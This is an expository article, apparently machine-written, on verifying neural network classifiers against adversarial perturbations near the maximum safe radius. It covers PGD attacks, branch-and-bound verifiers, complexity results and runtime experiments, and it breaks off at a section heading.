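# Exact verification and adversarial attacks near a neural network's maximum safe radius

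## What verifiers and attacks can each establish

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a chosen set. Its standard test case is image classification, where a change too slight for a person to notice can alter the label a network gives a picture. A picture changed in this way is called an adversarial example. A verifier tries to prove that no change up to a given size alters the label, while an adversarial attack searches for a change that does. Verifiers tend to run out of time near the size at which such a change first becomes possible, which has led to the claim that the hardest questions lie there. Whether the claim holds depends partly on what verifiers and attacks can each establish at any size.

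### One threshold for each input

A classifier takes an input x, here a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, computes a score for each class, and answers with the highest-scoring class. Most of the networks in this literature are ReLU networks, in which each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed weights, adds constants, and sets every negative result to zero. The margin at x is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The classifier is correct if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative. A margin of zero is a tie, which counts as a failure here.

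The usual measure of a change is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any one coordinate. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an input x₀ contains every picture that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each pixel. This ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε. A common setting, ε = 8/255, lets each colour value change by up to eight steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, their survey of methods with guarantees, put the question as a minimisation. For each wrong class, find the point in the ball where the correct class leads it by the least. If that lead is above zero for every wrong class, the network is robust at x₀ for that ε. Keeping only the smallest of these leads gives a single number, the minimum margin:

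m(ε) = min { margin(x) : ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε }

An instance (one network, one input, one ε) is robust when m(ε) > 0 and violated otherwise.

At ε = 0 the ball is just x₀, so m(0) is the ordinary margin, which is positive if the network gets the unaltered picture right. Raising ε adds points to the ball and removes none. The minimum over a larger collection can stay where it was or drop, but it cannot rise. This holds even though the margin itself may go up and down along any particular path: a network can misclassify a point 0.03 away from x₀ and classify correctly a point 0.05 away in the same direction. The first point remains inside every larger ball, and so m(ε), once it has reached zero, never becomes positive again. Each correctly classified input therefore has one threshold r*, the distance to the nearest misclassified point. Below r* the instance is robust, and from r* upwards it is violated.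 (Li and colleagues leave the surface of the ball out of the ball, where other definitions include it. The choice matters only at ε = r* exactly.)

"Maximum safe radius", one of several names for this threshold, goes back to Min Wu, Marta Kwiatkowska and their co-authors, mostly at Oxford. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the radius of the largest ball around the input that contains no adversarial example. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the minimum distance to an adversarial example. The two definitions give the same number for the ℓ∞ norm but differ for the ℓ0 norm, which counts altered pixels. If altering three pixels can fool the network but altering fewer cannot, the nearest adversarial example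 is at distance 3, but the procedure of Ruan and colleagues returns a maximum safe radius of 2. Wu's doctoral thesis, *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2020), gives the plainest definition, that all points within the radius are safe and an adversarial example must exist beyond it.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, prefer the term "critical ε" and list "adversarial radius", "adversarial result" and "maximum perturbation bound" as synonyms. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, use "maximum allowable disturbance" for both r* and the ε that a user picks. People who build attacks usually refer to the minimum adversarial distortion. Bosman and colleagues note that, in theory, this distortion and the critical ε differ by an indistinguishably small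 amount.

### What a proof has to cover

A verifier receives an instance and returns "robust", "violated" or "unknown". Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. Termination is a separate requirement, which means that the verifier finishes in a finite number of steps. A verifier with all three properties eventually gives the right answer to every instance. An early example is Reluplex (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which was built to either prove a property of a network or produce a counterexample, a perturbed input within ε that violates the property.

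An incomplete verifier is faster but cannot decide every instance. It replaces the network with a relaxation, a simpler and larger set of possible behaviours, and computes a lower bound on m(ε). A bound of +0.2 settles the instance, because the true minimum cannot be lower. If the bound is −0.3, the true minimum could be −0.1, or it could be +0.1 and the relaxation too loose to show it, so a sound verifier has to answer "unknown". Complete verifiers commonly continue with branch and bound, splitting the instance into cases until each is decided.

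A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has no time limit, and users set time limits. One that times out after five minutes has established no more than an incomplete verifier that returned "unknown". The guarantee also applies to the network as a function on exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude the effect of floating-point arithmetic on verifiers from their survey.

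Violated instances are easier to confirm than robust ones, because one counterexample is enough. Suppose somebody claims that a picture is a counterexample at ε = 0.03. To check this, we subtract the original image to confirm that no pixel has changed by more than 0.03, then run the network once to get the label. The check is the same whether the picture came from a crude attack, a verifier or a lucky guess.

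No single picture can prove that an instance is robust, because the claim covers every point in the ball, and there are far too many to try one by one. A handwritten digit from the MNIST data set has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the cube around it has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, roughly 10²³⁶, and the lowest margin need not lie at a corner. Random sampling does not solve this problem, since it can easily miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. A proof has to cover whole regions of the ball at once, for example by bounding the values that each layer can take over a region.

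### How attacks search

Attacks do better than random sampling because they follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input makes the network's error grow fastest. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give its update for the ℓ∞ norm as, in slightly simplified notation,

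xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

where L is a loss that is large when the network does badly on the correct label y, α is the step size, and Π is the projection back into the ball. The attack runs as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point in the ball around x₀.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, and keep only its sign.
3. Move each pixel by α in the direction of that sign.
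4. Pull back to the nearest permitted value any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value, or has left the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from the gradient step until the network misclassifies the point or the steps run out, then restart from a fresh random point.

Suppose a pixel's original value is 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, and the random start puts it at 0.52. If the gradient is positive, the first step moves the pixel to 0.53. If the gradient is positive again, the second step moves it to 0.54, and the projection returns it to 0.53, the edge of the ball. Other norms change both the shape of the ball and the direction of the step. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the general formula, which replaces the gradient's sign with the steepest direction under the chosen norm.

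Step 5 matters because the loss has many local maxima, points where every small step lowers the loss even though it may be higher elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this limits attacks in practice. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five pictures from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The maxima were about as far apart as random points in the ball, but their loss values clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based method would do much better. They also acknowledged that isolated maxima with much larger values could exist, and that nobody can be certain an attack has found the worst case.

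Restarts do change results, sometimes appreciably. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that a CIFAR-10 network kept 57.4% accuracy under the ordinary PGD evaluation and 57.2% when the attack took 100 steps without restarts. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, combined 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and reduced accuracy to 52.9%. He used a subset of 1,000 pictures, so sampling chance could account for a point or two of the drop, though probably not for all of it. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts per input raised attack success on all four data sets but did not change which type of network came out as more vulnerable. These results are compatible with the tight clusters that Mądry and colleagues saw, because when the best margin an attack can reach is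 close to zero, a slightly better maximum is enough to turn a failure into a counterexample.

Attacks can also fail for reasons unrelated to the number of restarts. Some defences distort the gradient so that it no longer leads towards adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues warn that this can stop a gradient-based attack without reducing the number of adversarial examples in the ball. To the attacker, the failed run looks the same as one on a robust network.

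PGD works at a fixed ε. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) contrasts fixed-ε attacks with minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that causes any misclassification. Maximising the loss does not favour points close to x₀, and a fixed-ε attack may well move the full distance ε. Success at ε = 0.031 therefore often yields a counterexample at a distance of about 0.031, even if a nearer one exists. A minimum-norm attack trades confidence in the wrong answer for a shorter distance. To find nearer counterexamples, the minimum-norm attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) begins each restart at half the distance of the best counterexample so far.

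The output of a minimum-norm attack also shows whether the attack succeeds at a fixed ε. *σ-zero* (2024), which presents an attack that minimizes the number of altered pixels, compares it with fixed-budget attacks by discarding every perturbation above the budget. Estimating the minimum norm with PGD, a fixed-budget attack, requires running it repeatedly at smaller and smaller ε.

### Bounds from below and above

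A proof at radius ε means that r* is larger than ε. A counterexample at distance d means that r* is at most d. No other result from these programs establishes anything certain about r*. A failed attack does not raise the lower bound, and an "unknown" or a time-out changes neither bound. Li and colleagues describe attacks and verification as approaching the same goal from two sides, over-estimation and under-estimation. An attack that always found a counterexample when one existed would be a complete verifier.

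Suppose a verifier has proved an input safe to a radius of 0.020 and an attack has found a counterexample at a distance of 0.031. At ε = 0.010 the instance is robust, and no further computation is needed, because the ball of radius 0.010 lies inside the one the proof covers. At ε = 0.040 it is violated, as the same counterexample shows. At ε = 0.025 the answer is unknown. If an attack fails at 0.025, even after thousands of restarts, robustness may reasonably seem more likely, but r* could still be anywhere above 0.020 and up to 0.031. The width of that range, 0.011, is the verification gap.

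Each input has only one threshold, so a complete verifier can close the gap between the lower and upper limits by bisection. It tests the radius midway between them, which becomes the new upper limit if the answer is "violated" and the new lower limit if it is "robust". *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses such a search between 0/255 and 16/255 to choose an ε for each test image. Bosman and colleagues test several radii in parallel, so one result can make other queries redundant. For instance, a proof of robustness at 0.020 would cancel a query still running at 0.015. Their search uses a discrete grid of radii, so a gap of at least one grid step always remains. Time-outs and memory shortages widen it.

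Attacks alone give only an upper bound on r*. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use the distances that minimum-norm attacks return to plot the share of pictures that survive as ε grows. Each distance is at least r*, so the plotted share is never lower than the true one. Running a large pool of attacks and keeping the shortest distance for each picture tightens the estimate, but that distance may still exceed the true minimum. They point out that a high curve can come from a strong defence or from a weak attack.

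An attack and a proof together place the true value between two known numbers, but the gap between those numbers does not show which tool fell short. In the invented case, the gap is 0.011 whether r* is 0.021 or 0.030. If r* is 0.021, the verifier is nearly exact and the attack's distance is almost 50% too large. If r* is 0.030, the attack is nearly exact and the proven radius is a third below r*.

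## Why proofs become expensive below the boundary and attacks succeed above it

The proven radius stops rising when the verifier can't settle every case in the time allowed, and attacks stop finding closer counterexamples when the gradient leads them to the wrong part of the ball. Together, these limits keep the verification gap open. The way a verifier handles a single ReLU helps explain how both difficulties change as ε passes r*.

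### A ReLU as a switch

Without its ReLUs, a network would be a single linear function, and setting each pixel to its highest or lowest allowed value, depending on the sign of its weight, would give the minimum margin over a cube. This method fails with ReLUs because the network follows a different linear formula for each combination of ReLUs that are on (those with positive inputs).

Over a small ball, many ReLUs never change state. Suppose a verifier has worked out that a ReLU's incoming value s stays between l and u for every picture within ε. If l is zero or more, the unit is on throughout the ball and its output y equals s. If u is zero or less, the unit is off throughout and y is zero. A unit with l below zero and u above zero is an unstable neuron, and only there does the bend still matter. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer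 Programming*, describe such a unit exactly with a switch a, which can be only 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ s,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ s − l·(1 − a)

When a = 0, the inequality y ≤ u·a becomes y ≤ 0, so combined with y ≥ 0 it gives y = 0. When a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ s, so combined with y ≥ s it gives y = s. Other linear conditions relate each layer to the one before and keep every pixel within ε of its original value. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which has linear conditions and requires some variables to be whole numbers. It has a solution with a negative or zero margin exactly when the ball contains a counterexample. The program is hard to solve because k unstable neurons allow up to 2ᵏ settings of the switches.

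If the switch can take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The permitted points on a graph of y against s then fill a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) shows that this triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU considered alone. The error is largest at s = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle permits any value up to −u·l/(u − l). Because the linear program is a relaxation, its minimum is a lower bound on m(ε).

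### Splitting the ball into cases

When the triangles are too loose to settle an instance, a complete verifier can restore the switches a few at a time. This method is called branch and bound, and its simplest form works as follows.

1. Solve the relaxed program for the whole ball. If the minimum is positive, the instance is robust.
2. Otherwise, run the real network on the picture at which the relaxed minimum occurs. If the network misclassifies it, the instance is violated.
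3. If neither test settles the matter, choose an unstable neuron and create two cases, one with s ≥ 0 and one with s ≤ 0. The neuron is linear in both, so its triangle disappears.
4. Treat each case in the same way. A case closes when its relaxed minimum is positive or when no picture satisfies its conditions.

Closing every case proves the instance robust. A single counterexample, from any case or from a separate attack, ends the search. Each split removes a triangle, so the search must eventually stop. Once a case has no triangles left, the network is linear there and the linear program is exact.

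*Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) points out that most complete verifiers fit this pattern, with relaxations supplying lower bounds and adversarial examples supplying upper bounds. Reluplex fits too, although it looks different. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes how Reluplex keeps a tentative value for every variable in the network, repairs violated linear conditions first, and then repairs ReLUs whose outputs do not match their inputs. If the repairs do not settle the question, it splits on a ReLU and creates a subproblem for each of its two states. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) adds that the search can stop early if no violated ReLU remains, because the tentative values then describe a real counterexample.

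Solvers often explore far fewer cases than the theoretical limit. Tjeng and colleagues verified an MNIST network at ε = 0.1 in which, on average, about 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs were unstable. Those 121 allow 2¹²¹ on/off combinations, more than 10³⁶, yet the solver explored a mean of 1.91 cases per picture and a median of zero.

### What it takes to close a case

The relaxed minimum in each case is the true minimum margin minus the error that the relaxation introduces:

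lower bound = true minimum margin of the case − relaxation error

A case therefore closes only if its relaxation error is smaller than its true minimum margin. Raising ε towards r* makes this harder because the error grows and the margin shrinks.

A network's scores change continuously with its input, so the minimum margin m(ε) shrinks to zero as ε increases toward r*. A case that contains the worst point in the ball has this margin, and the verifier can prove it only if the relaxation error is smaller. An error of 0.4 is small enough when m(ε) is 0.5, but when m(ε) is 0.001, the verifier may have to remove nearly every triangle that affects the result. Cases far from the worst point can have larger margins, so the verifier can close them early.

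The triangles also grow as ε increases. For example, a first-layer neuron might have an incoming value of 0.5 for the original picture and weights whose absolute values add up to 10. Within ε, the incoming value ranges over 0.5 ± 10ε, so the neuron is stable up to ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.06, the range is −0.1 to 1.1 and the triangle's largest error is 0.09. That error rises to 0.24 at ε = 0.08 and 0.375 at ε = 0.10. Other neurons become unstable at other radii, and each adds another triangle. The effect compounds in later layers because a loose range for one neuron loosens the ranges of the neurons it feeds.

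Tjeng and colleagues isolated the effect of loose ranges in one experiment. For the MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, they kept ε at 0.1 but computed the ranges as if each pixel could take any valid value, adding the limit of 0.1 only afterwards. This made the triangles bigger without changing the question or the true margins. The mean number of cases rose from 1.91 to about 650, and the mean solve time, excluding the time to compute the ranges, rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

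Their comparison of different networks, also at ε = 0.1, is consistent with this. Verifying a network with 48,064 ReLUs, about 312 of them unstable, took 46 seconds per picture on average. Verifying one with only 500 ReLUs, about 298 of them unstable, took 312 seconds. The number of unstable neurons cannot fully explain the difference, since the larger network had slightly more of them and was still faster to verify. Before searching, the solver could discard almost seven of the nine wrong classes on average for the larger network, but none for the smaller one.

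Branching becomes necessary well before r*. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that the triangle relaxation can give, solving separate linear programs for the range of every neuron. The closest counterexamples PGD found were still 1.5 to 5 times as far away as the radii they could prove, though PGD may have missed closer ones. Tjeng and colleagues removed this ambiguity by computing exact minimum distances on small MNIST networks. In the ℓ∞ norm, the best bound from the incomplete verifiers was less than half the true distance. To prove a larger radius, a verifier has to start branching at about half of r*, or earlier.

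### Twenty pairs that cancel

An artificial network makes it possible to count the cases exactly. It has 21 inputs, z and x₁ to x₂₀, all equal to zero at the centre of the ball and free to move anywhere in [−ε, ε]. Its margin is

1 − z − Σ g(xᵢ), where g(t) = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) − t

If t is positive, g(t) = t − 0 − t = 0. If t is negative, g(t) = 0 − (−t) − t = 0. The xᵢ therefore have no effect on the margin, which is always 1 − z. The minimum margin is 1 − ε, so r* is 1.

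The triangle relaxation does not capture the cancellation. Each ReLU's input lies between −ε and ε, so at xᵢ = 0 the triangle for ReLU(xᵢ) permits an output as high as ε/2, while the triangle for ReLU(−xᵢ) still permits 0. The relaxed value of g(0) can therefore reach ε/2, and no other xᵢ gives a larger error. Over twenty pairs, these errors add up to 10ε, which leaves a lower bound of 1 − ε − 10ε = 1 − 11ε. This bound is positive only for ε below 1/11, or about 0.091.

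Splitting on ReLU(xᵢ) fixes the sign of xᵢ and so settles both ReLUs in the pair, but it does nothing for the other pairs. After k pairs have been split, the bound in every case is

1 − ε − (20 − k)·ε/2

All the cases look alike, so every branch has to reach the same depth k, and a proof needs 2ᵏ cases. At ε = 0.2, for instance, twelve splits give a bound of exactly zero, which is not enough, and a thirteenth raises it to 0.1.

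| ε | True minimum margin | Bound before splitting | Pairs to split | Cases in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | −1.20 | 13 | 8,192 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −4.50 | 19 | 524,288 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | −8.90 | 20 | 1,048,576 |

At ε = 1.01 the instance is violated, and one gradient step finds a counterexample. The margin falls by 1 for every unit that z rises, so a step of length ε from the centre takes z to 1.01, where the margin is −0.01. The step's effect on the xᵢ does not matter. Branch and bound would not need the attack here, because its first relaxed minimum also lies at z = 1.01. The number of cases it must examine drops from more than a million just below r* to one just above it.

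Below r* = 1, however, the number of cases the verifier must check stops growing at ε = 2/3. It doubles thirteen of its twenty times by ε = 0.2. From ε = 2/3 onwards, leaving even one pair unsplit makes the bound too loose to prove robustness, so the verifier has to split all twenty pairs, and the number of cases stays at 1,048,576 until ε reaches 1. A verifier with time for 100,000 cases would prove robustness only for radii below 1/3. If the attack's closest counterexample were at distance 1, the verification gap would run from 1/3 to r*.

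The example uses exact cancellation specifically to defeat triangle relaxations. A relaxation that treated the two ReLUs of a pair together would capture the fact that their difference is always xᵢ, and the proof would need only one case at every ε below r*. Lim and colleagues mention recent work on relaxations that go beyond single ReLUs. A trained network is unlikely to contain twenty exact cancellations, and its cases will not be equally hard, so a good choice of splits can save a great deal of work. The example shows that the work needed for a proof can grow exponentially even when ε is well below r*.

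### A corner that sampling cannot find

Just above r* there are counterexamples, but they can occupy a minute part of the ball. Suppose the margin is linear in d coordinates with equal weights, c − w(δ₁ + … + δ_d), where δᵢ is the change to coordinate i and c and w are positive. It is lowest at the corner where every δᵢ equals ε, and it first reaches zero at r* = c/(wd). For a slightly larger ε, a point is misclassified only if its coordinates fall short of that corner by no more than d(ε − r*) in total. These points form a small pyramid-like region at the corner, and its share of the box is

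(d(ε − r*))ᵈ / (d!·(2ε)ᵈ)

The formula is exact as long as the region stays inside the box, which for d = 10 means up to ε = 1.25r*. At ε = 1.01r*, the region fills about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ of the box. A computer testing a million random points per second would need more than a million years, on average, to hit it once. At ε = 1.1r*, the share is still only about 10⁻¹⁰. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit at ε = 1.01r*, the region extends outside the box, so the formula gives only an upper limit, which is below 10⁻¹⁴⁶⁸.

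A gradient attack succeeds even at this margin. The gradient is the same at every point, so a signed step of length ε from the centre moves every coordinate by ε in the right direction and reaches the corner exactly. The size of the violating region does not matter, because the attack never searches the rest of the box.

When the margin is non-linear, its gradient can direct an attack away from the adversarial examples. Let the margin be the average of h(x₁), …, h(x₁₀), where h is 0.6 at −1, rises linearly to 1 at 0.5, and then falls linearly to −0.05 at 1. The inputs lie in a ball of radius ε = 1 around zero. If all ten coordinates are 1, the margin is −0.05. Changing just one of them to −1 raises the margin to 0.015, which makes the classification correct. The threshold r* is about 0.976, so ε is only about 2% above it.

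PGD from the centre fails on this network because the margin decreases as each coordinate moves towards −1, so the attack ends with every coordinate at −1, where the margin is still 0.6. A random start with small steps succeeds only if all ten coordinates begin above 0.5. Each has a one-in-four chance of this, so the attack succeeds about once in 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 restarts.

A verifier can decide whether the same network is robust at any radius without splitting the problem into cases. Each h needs only one ReLU, and no two ReLUs share an input. The relaxed minimum therefore falls at corners of the triangles, where the relaxed output equals the real one, so the bound is exact. Just below r*, the first linear program proves robustness. Just above r*, it produces the counterexample that PGD would need about a million restarts to find. A small margin makes a proof slow only when the relaxation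 error is large compared with the margin, and here that error is zero.

Trained networks fall somewhere between these constructed examples. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to miss a counterexample when the nearest one was at a distance close to ε. Attacks that fail at ε may still succeed at a slightly larger radius, since *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) reports that a pool of attacks overestimated r* by only a few per cent on average on small networks.

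If the attack misses, the verifier has to find the counterexample itself, and its running time may not drop once ε passes r*. When ε is only slightly above r*, most of the ball is still correctly classified, and cases near the violating region have margins almost as small as those just below r*. If the verifier searches those cases first, it can spend as long on them as a proof would take. How quickly it reaches a case that contains a counterexample depends on the order in which it splits neurons and visits cases.

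Verifiers that search outward from the original input produce a different curve, in which the work grows with ε up to r* and then levels off. Lim and colleagues describe two of them, GeoCert (Jordan and co-authors, 2019) and their own faster LayerCert. Both explore the network's linear regions in order of distance from the input. They stop when they reach the requested radius or when the nearest misclassified point found so far is closer than the next region. The work levels off beyond r* because the search ends once it has covered everything closer than the nearest misclassified point, even if ε is larger.

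### What the complexity results cover

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how fast the computation needed in the worst case grows with the problem's size. A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer always has evidence that anyone can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. The question "does this ball contain a counterexample?" is in NP because the counterexample is the evidence, and one run of the network checks it. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems.

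Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and warned that Reluplex must therefore perform poorly in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi showed that deciding whether an ℓ∞ attack on a ReLU classifier exists is also NP-complete when inputs have finite precision, as in image files. Proving that no counterexample exists is therefore coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose "no" answers have evidence that can be checked quickly.

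Their proof turns logical formulas into networks. The 3SAT problem is to find values for variables that make every clause in a list true, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or not b or c" then equals 1 − ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c), which is 0 only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. With n such clauses, a further ReLU applied to their sum minus (n − 1) outputs 1 only if every clause is true. If the network chooses its label from this output, finding an input that changes the label means solving the formula. A full proof must also deal with inputs between 0 and 1. A fast attack that always worked would therefore solve 3SAT quickly, and 3SAT is NP-complete.

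The theorem describes how worst-case difficulty grows with network size, across all combinations of network, input and ε. It does not track how difficulty changes with ε for a single network, so none of this shows at which radii a given network is hard to verify. Marro and Lombardi also state that they chose the networks in their proofs without considering how likely such networks are to arise in natural settings, and that average-case results would require assumptions about the training data.

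The difference between NP and coNP concerns how easily someone can check an answer, so it does not show that robust instances take longer to solve than violated ones. A robust instance at a tiny ε may need only one linear program, while every available attack may fail on a violated instance at ε = r* + 0.0001.

Worst-case theory suggests that the hard instances are not all close to r*. Lim and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Weng and co-authors that it is NP-hard even to approximate r* within a factor that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. Suppose that every instance with ε below r*/2 or above 2r* were easy. Then we could quickly find r* to within a factor of about four by trying radii that double each time, with a time limit on each. For large networks, that would contradict the result unless P = NP. Weng and co-authors proved the result for the ℓ1 norm, which sums the sizes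 of all the changes, so this argument is only suggestive for the ℓ∞ norm.

### Hardness peaks in combinatorial search

Older work on combinatorial problems gives a more direct reason to expect difficulty near r*. Researchers measured how the computation needed to solve a problem depends on how demanding the question is. In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991) noted that many NP-complete problems are easy in typical cases. In one experiment, they generated random graphs and searched each for a Hamilton circuit, a closed route that visits every node exactly once. Graphs with few connections almost never had one, and the search soon ran out of options. Graphs with many connections had so many circuits that the search found one easily. The search needed the most computation in between, at the number of connections where the chance that a circuit exists drops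 to almost zero. They attribute this peak to the many near-solutions in graphs at this boundary, which differ greatly from one another and look promising until the search has almost completed them.

The travelling salesman problem resembles verification more closely. The task is to decide whether a round trip that visits every city on a map can have length at most L. The answer is "no" for every L below the length of the shortest tour and "yes" for every L at or above it, just as a counterexample exists only at radius r* or above. Gent and Walsh (1996), in *The TSP phase transition*, placed between 6 and 30 cities at random on a square, generated 1,000 maps for each size they tested, and ran branch and bound for a range of values of L. With 18 or more cities, the median number of search steps peaked clearly at the value of L for which half the maps had a tour. They obtained a similar pattern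 with sets of 24 US state capitals.

They also tried simulated annealing, a heuristic that can find a tour but cannot prove that none exists, much like an adversarial attack. The computation it needed rose rapidly as the permitted length decreased towards the boundary.

Gent and Walsh use the peak to explain why optimisation is hard. Finding the shortest tour requires showing that a tour of that length exists and that no tour one unit shorter does. These two questions lie on either side of the boundary. Computing r* likewise requires a counterexample at r* and a proof of robustness for every radius below it.

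A peak in the median over many maps does not show how difficulty changes for a single map as L passes the length of its shortest tour. John Slaney and Sylvie Thiébaux studied this in *On the Hardness of Decision and Optimisation Problems* (1998). According to the abstract collected by Slaney, Thiébaux and Walsh in *Search and Phase Transitions*, they express the difficulty of a yes-or-no question in terms of the difficulty of the full optimisation and the distance between the bound and the optimum. Their formula predicted the difficulty of Blocks World problems, planning puzzles about restacking blocks, much more accurately than earlier accounts. A 2000 follow-up with Philip Kilby reports that the yes-or-no question is typically much easier than optimisation unless the bound is too close to the optimum. For verification, the corresponding claim would be that difficulty depends on the distance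 from ε to r*.

Much larger experiments support part of this picture. McCreesh, Pettersson and Prosser (2019), in *Understanding the Empirical Hardness of Random Optimisation Problems*, solved tens of billions of random instances. One question was whether a random graph with 150 nodes contains a group of 20 nodes that are all connected to one another. For graphs without such a group, the counterpart of robust instances, the effort needed to answer kept rising with the density of connections until almost every graph had one. It peaked at a density of 0.780, where only one graph in 100,000 lacked such a group. Graphs that did have one were hardest at a lower density, 0.756, where about 63% of graphs had one. Finding the largest group took only slightly more effort than answering the hardest single yes-or-no question, and 2.2 times as much at the density where finding it was hardest.

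These studies disagree about how far the pattern extends. Cheeseman and colleagues claim that the boundary is preserved when one problem is translated into another. If so, it should also apply to verification, since any NP-complete problem can be translated into any other. Gent and Walsh argue that such translations usually distort the space of instances, so a peak in one problem does not guarantee a peak in the other. They leave open whether every NP-complete problem has a peak. McCreesh and colleagues point out that problems with more than one kind of constraint can behave in much more complicated ways.

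Even where difficulty peaks, some instances away from the peak are very hard. The hardest of Gent and Walsh's 1,000 maps could take orders of magnitude more search than the median one. Most maps with a generous permitted length were trivial, but a few were very hard. They attribute these cases to bad choices early in the search. In another paper, *The satisfiability constraint gap* (1996), they call the easy-hard-easy picture inadequate for logical formulas, because difficulty varies enormously in a region where most formulas have solutions. The equivalent in verification would be an instance with ε well above r* that the solver still fails to solve.

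None of these experiments involved a neural network. Most drew random instances and varied a setting that all the instances shared, whereas a verifier usually checks one trained network on inputs that each have their own r*. Another difference is that branch and bound for tours discards a partial tour once its length plus a lower bound on the rest exceeds the best tour so far, while a verifier's bounds come from triangles that grow with ε. In the twenty-pair network, this growth had most of its harmful effect at a fifth of r*, still far from the boundary.

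## Runtimes measured while the radius is varied

The most direct way to find the radii at which a verifier slows down on a trained network is to run it on the same image at many radii. Bosman and colleagues did this in 2025 for twelve small MNIST networks. They recorded the runtimes while searching for an estimate of each image's r*, so the search method affects the radii at which failures appear.

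### Two hundred radii for each image

The twelve networks are fully connected ReLU classifiers with standard training and test accuracies between 75.7% and 99.6%. For each network, the researchers took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images of MNIST and kept those that the network classified correctly. This left 2,301 image-network pairs. The 200 candidate radii ran from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. For each query (one run at one radius), a branch-and-bound verifier had one processor core and one hour.

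Plain bisection needs each answer before it can choose the next radius, so one slow query delays the whole search. The k-binary search method runs k queries at once, at radii that divide the remaining range into k + 1 equal parts. If the range is 0 to 0.3 and k is 2, the first queries test 0.1 and 0.2, and the program cancels either one if the other's answer makes it redundant.

The whole search ran five times on the training images, with different values of k, and produced 107,495 queries. Of these, 3,432 timed out and 6,205 ran out of memory. Every value of k led to the same estimates of r*, but the failures differed widely between values.

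| Queries at once (k) | Queries | Time-outs | Memory failures | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,547 | 119 | 5,643 | 206 |
| 2 | 13,516 | 191 | 131 | 1,961 |
| 4 | 21,025 | 1,228 | 140 | 6,499 |
| 8 | 32,646 | 1,677 | 86 | 15,949 |
| 16 | 25,761 | 217 | 205 | 12,398 |

All five rows cover the same 1,147 pairs with the same time limit. The search had fourteen times as many time-outs with eight parallel queries as with one. Nine-tenths of the memory failures occurred at k = 1, which is odd because a query running alone had the most memory available. The grand totals therefore depend heavily on how the search ran and are a poor measure of how hard the instances were.

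The theory behind k-binary search assumes that at most one query goes unanswered, in which case a search with k = 2 needs at most 11 queries. The measured searches averaged 11.78 queries, with a maximum of 19, so unanswered queries were common enough to break the assumption.

Few of the failed queries affected the result. For k = 2, with training and test images combined, 61 of the 2,301 pairs (just under 3%) still had a failed query between the proven radius and the smallest radius with a counterexample. In all the other pairs, the verification gap narrowed to a single grid step.

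### Why unresolved queries collect around r*

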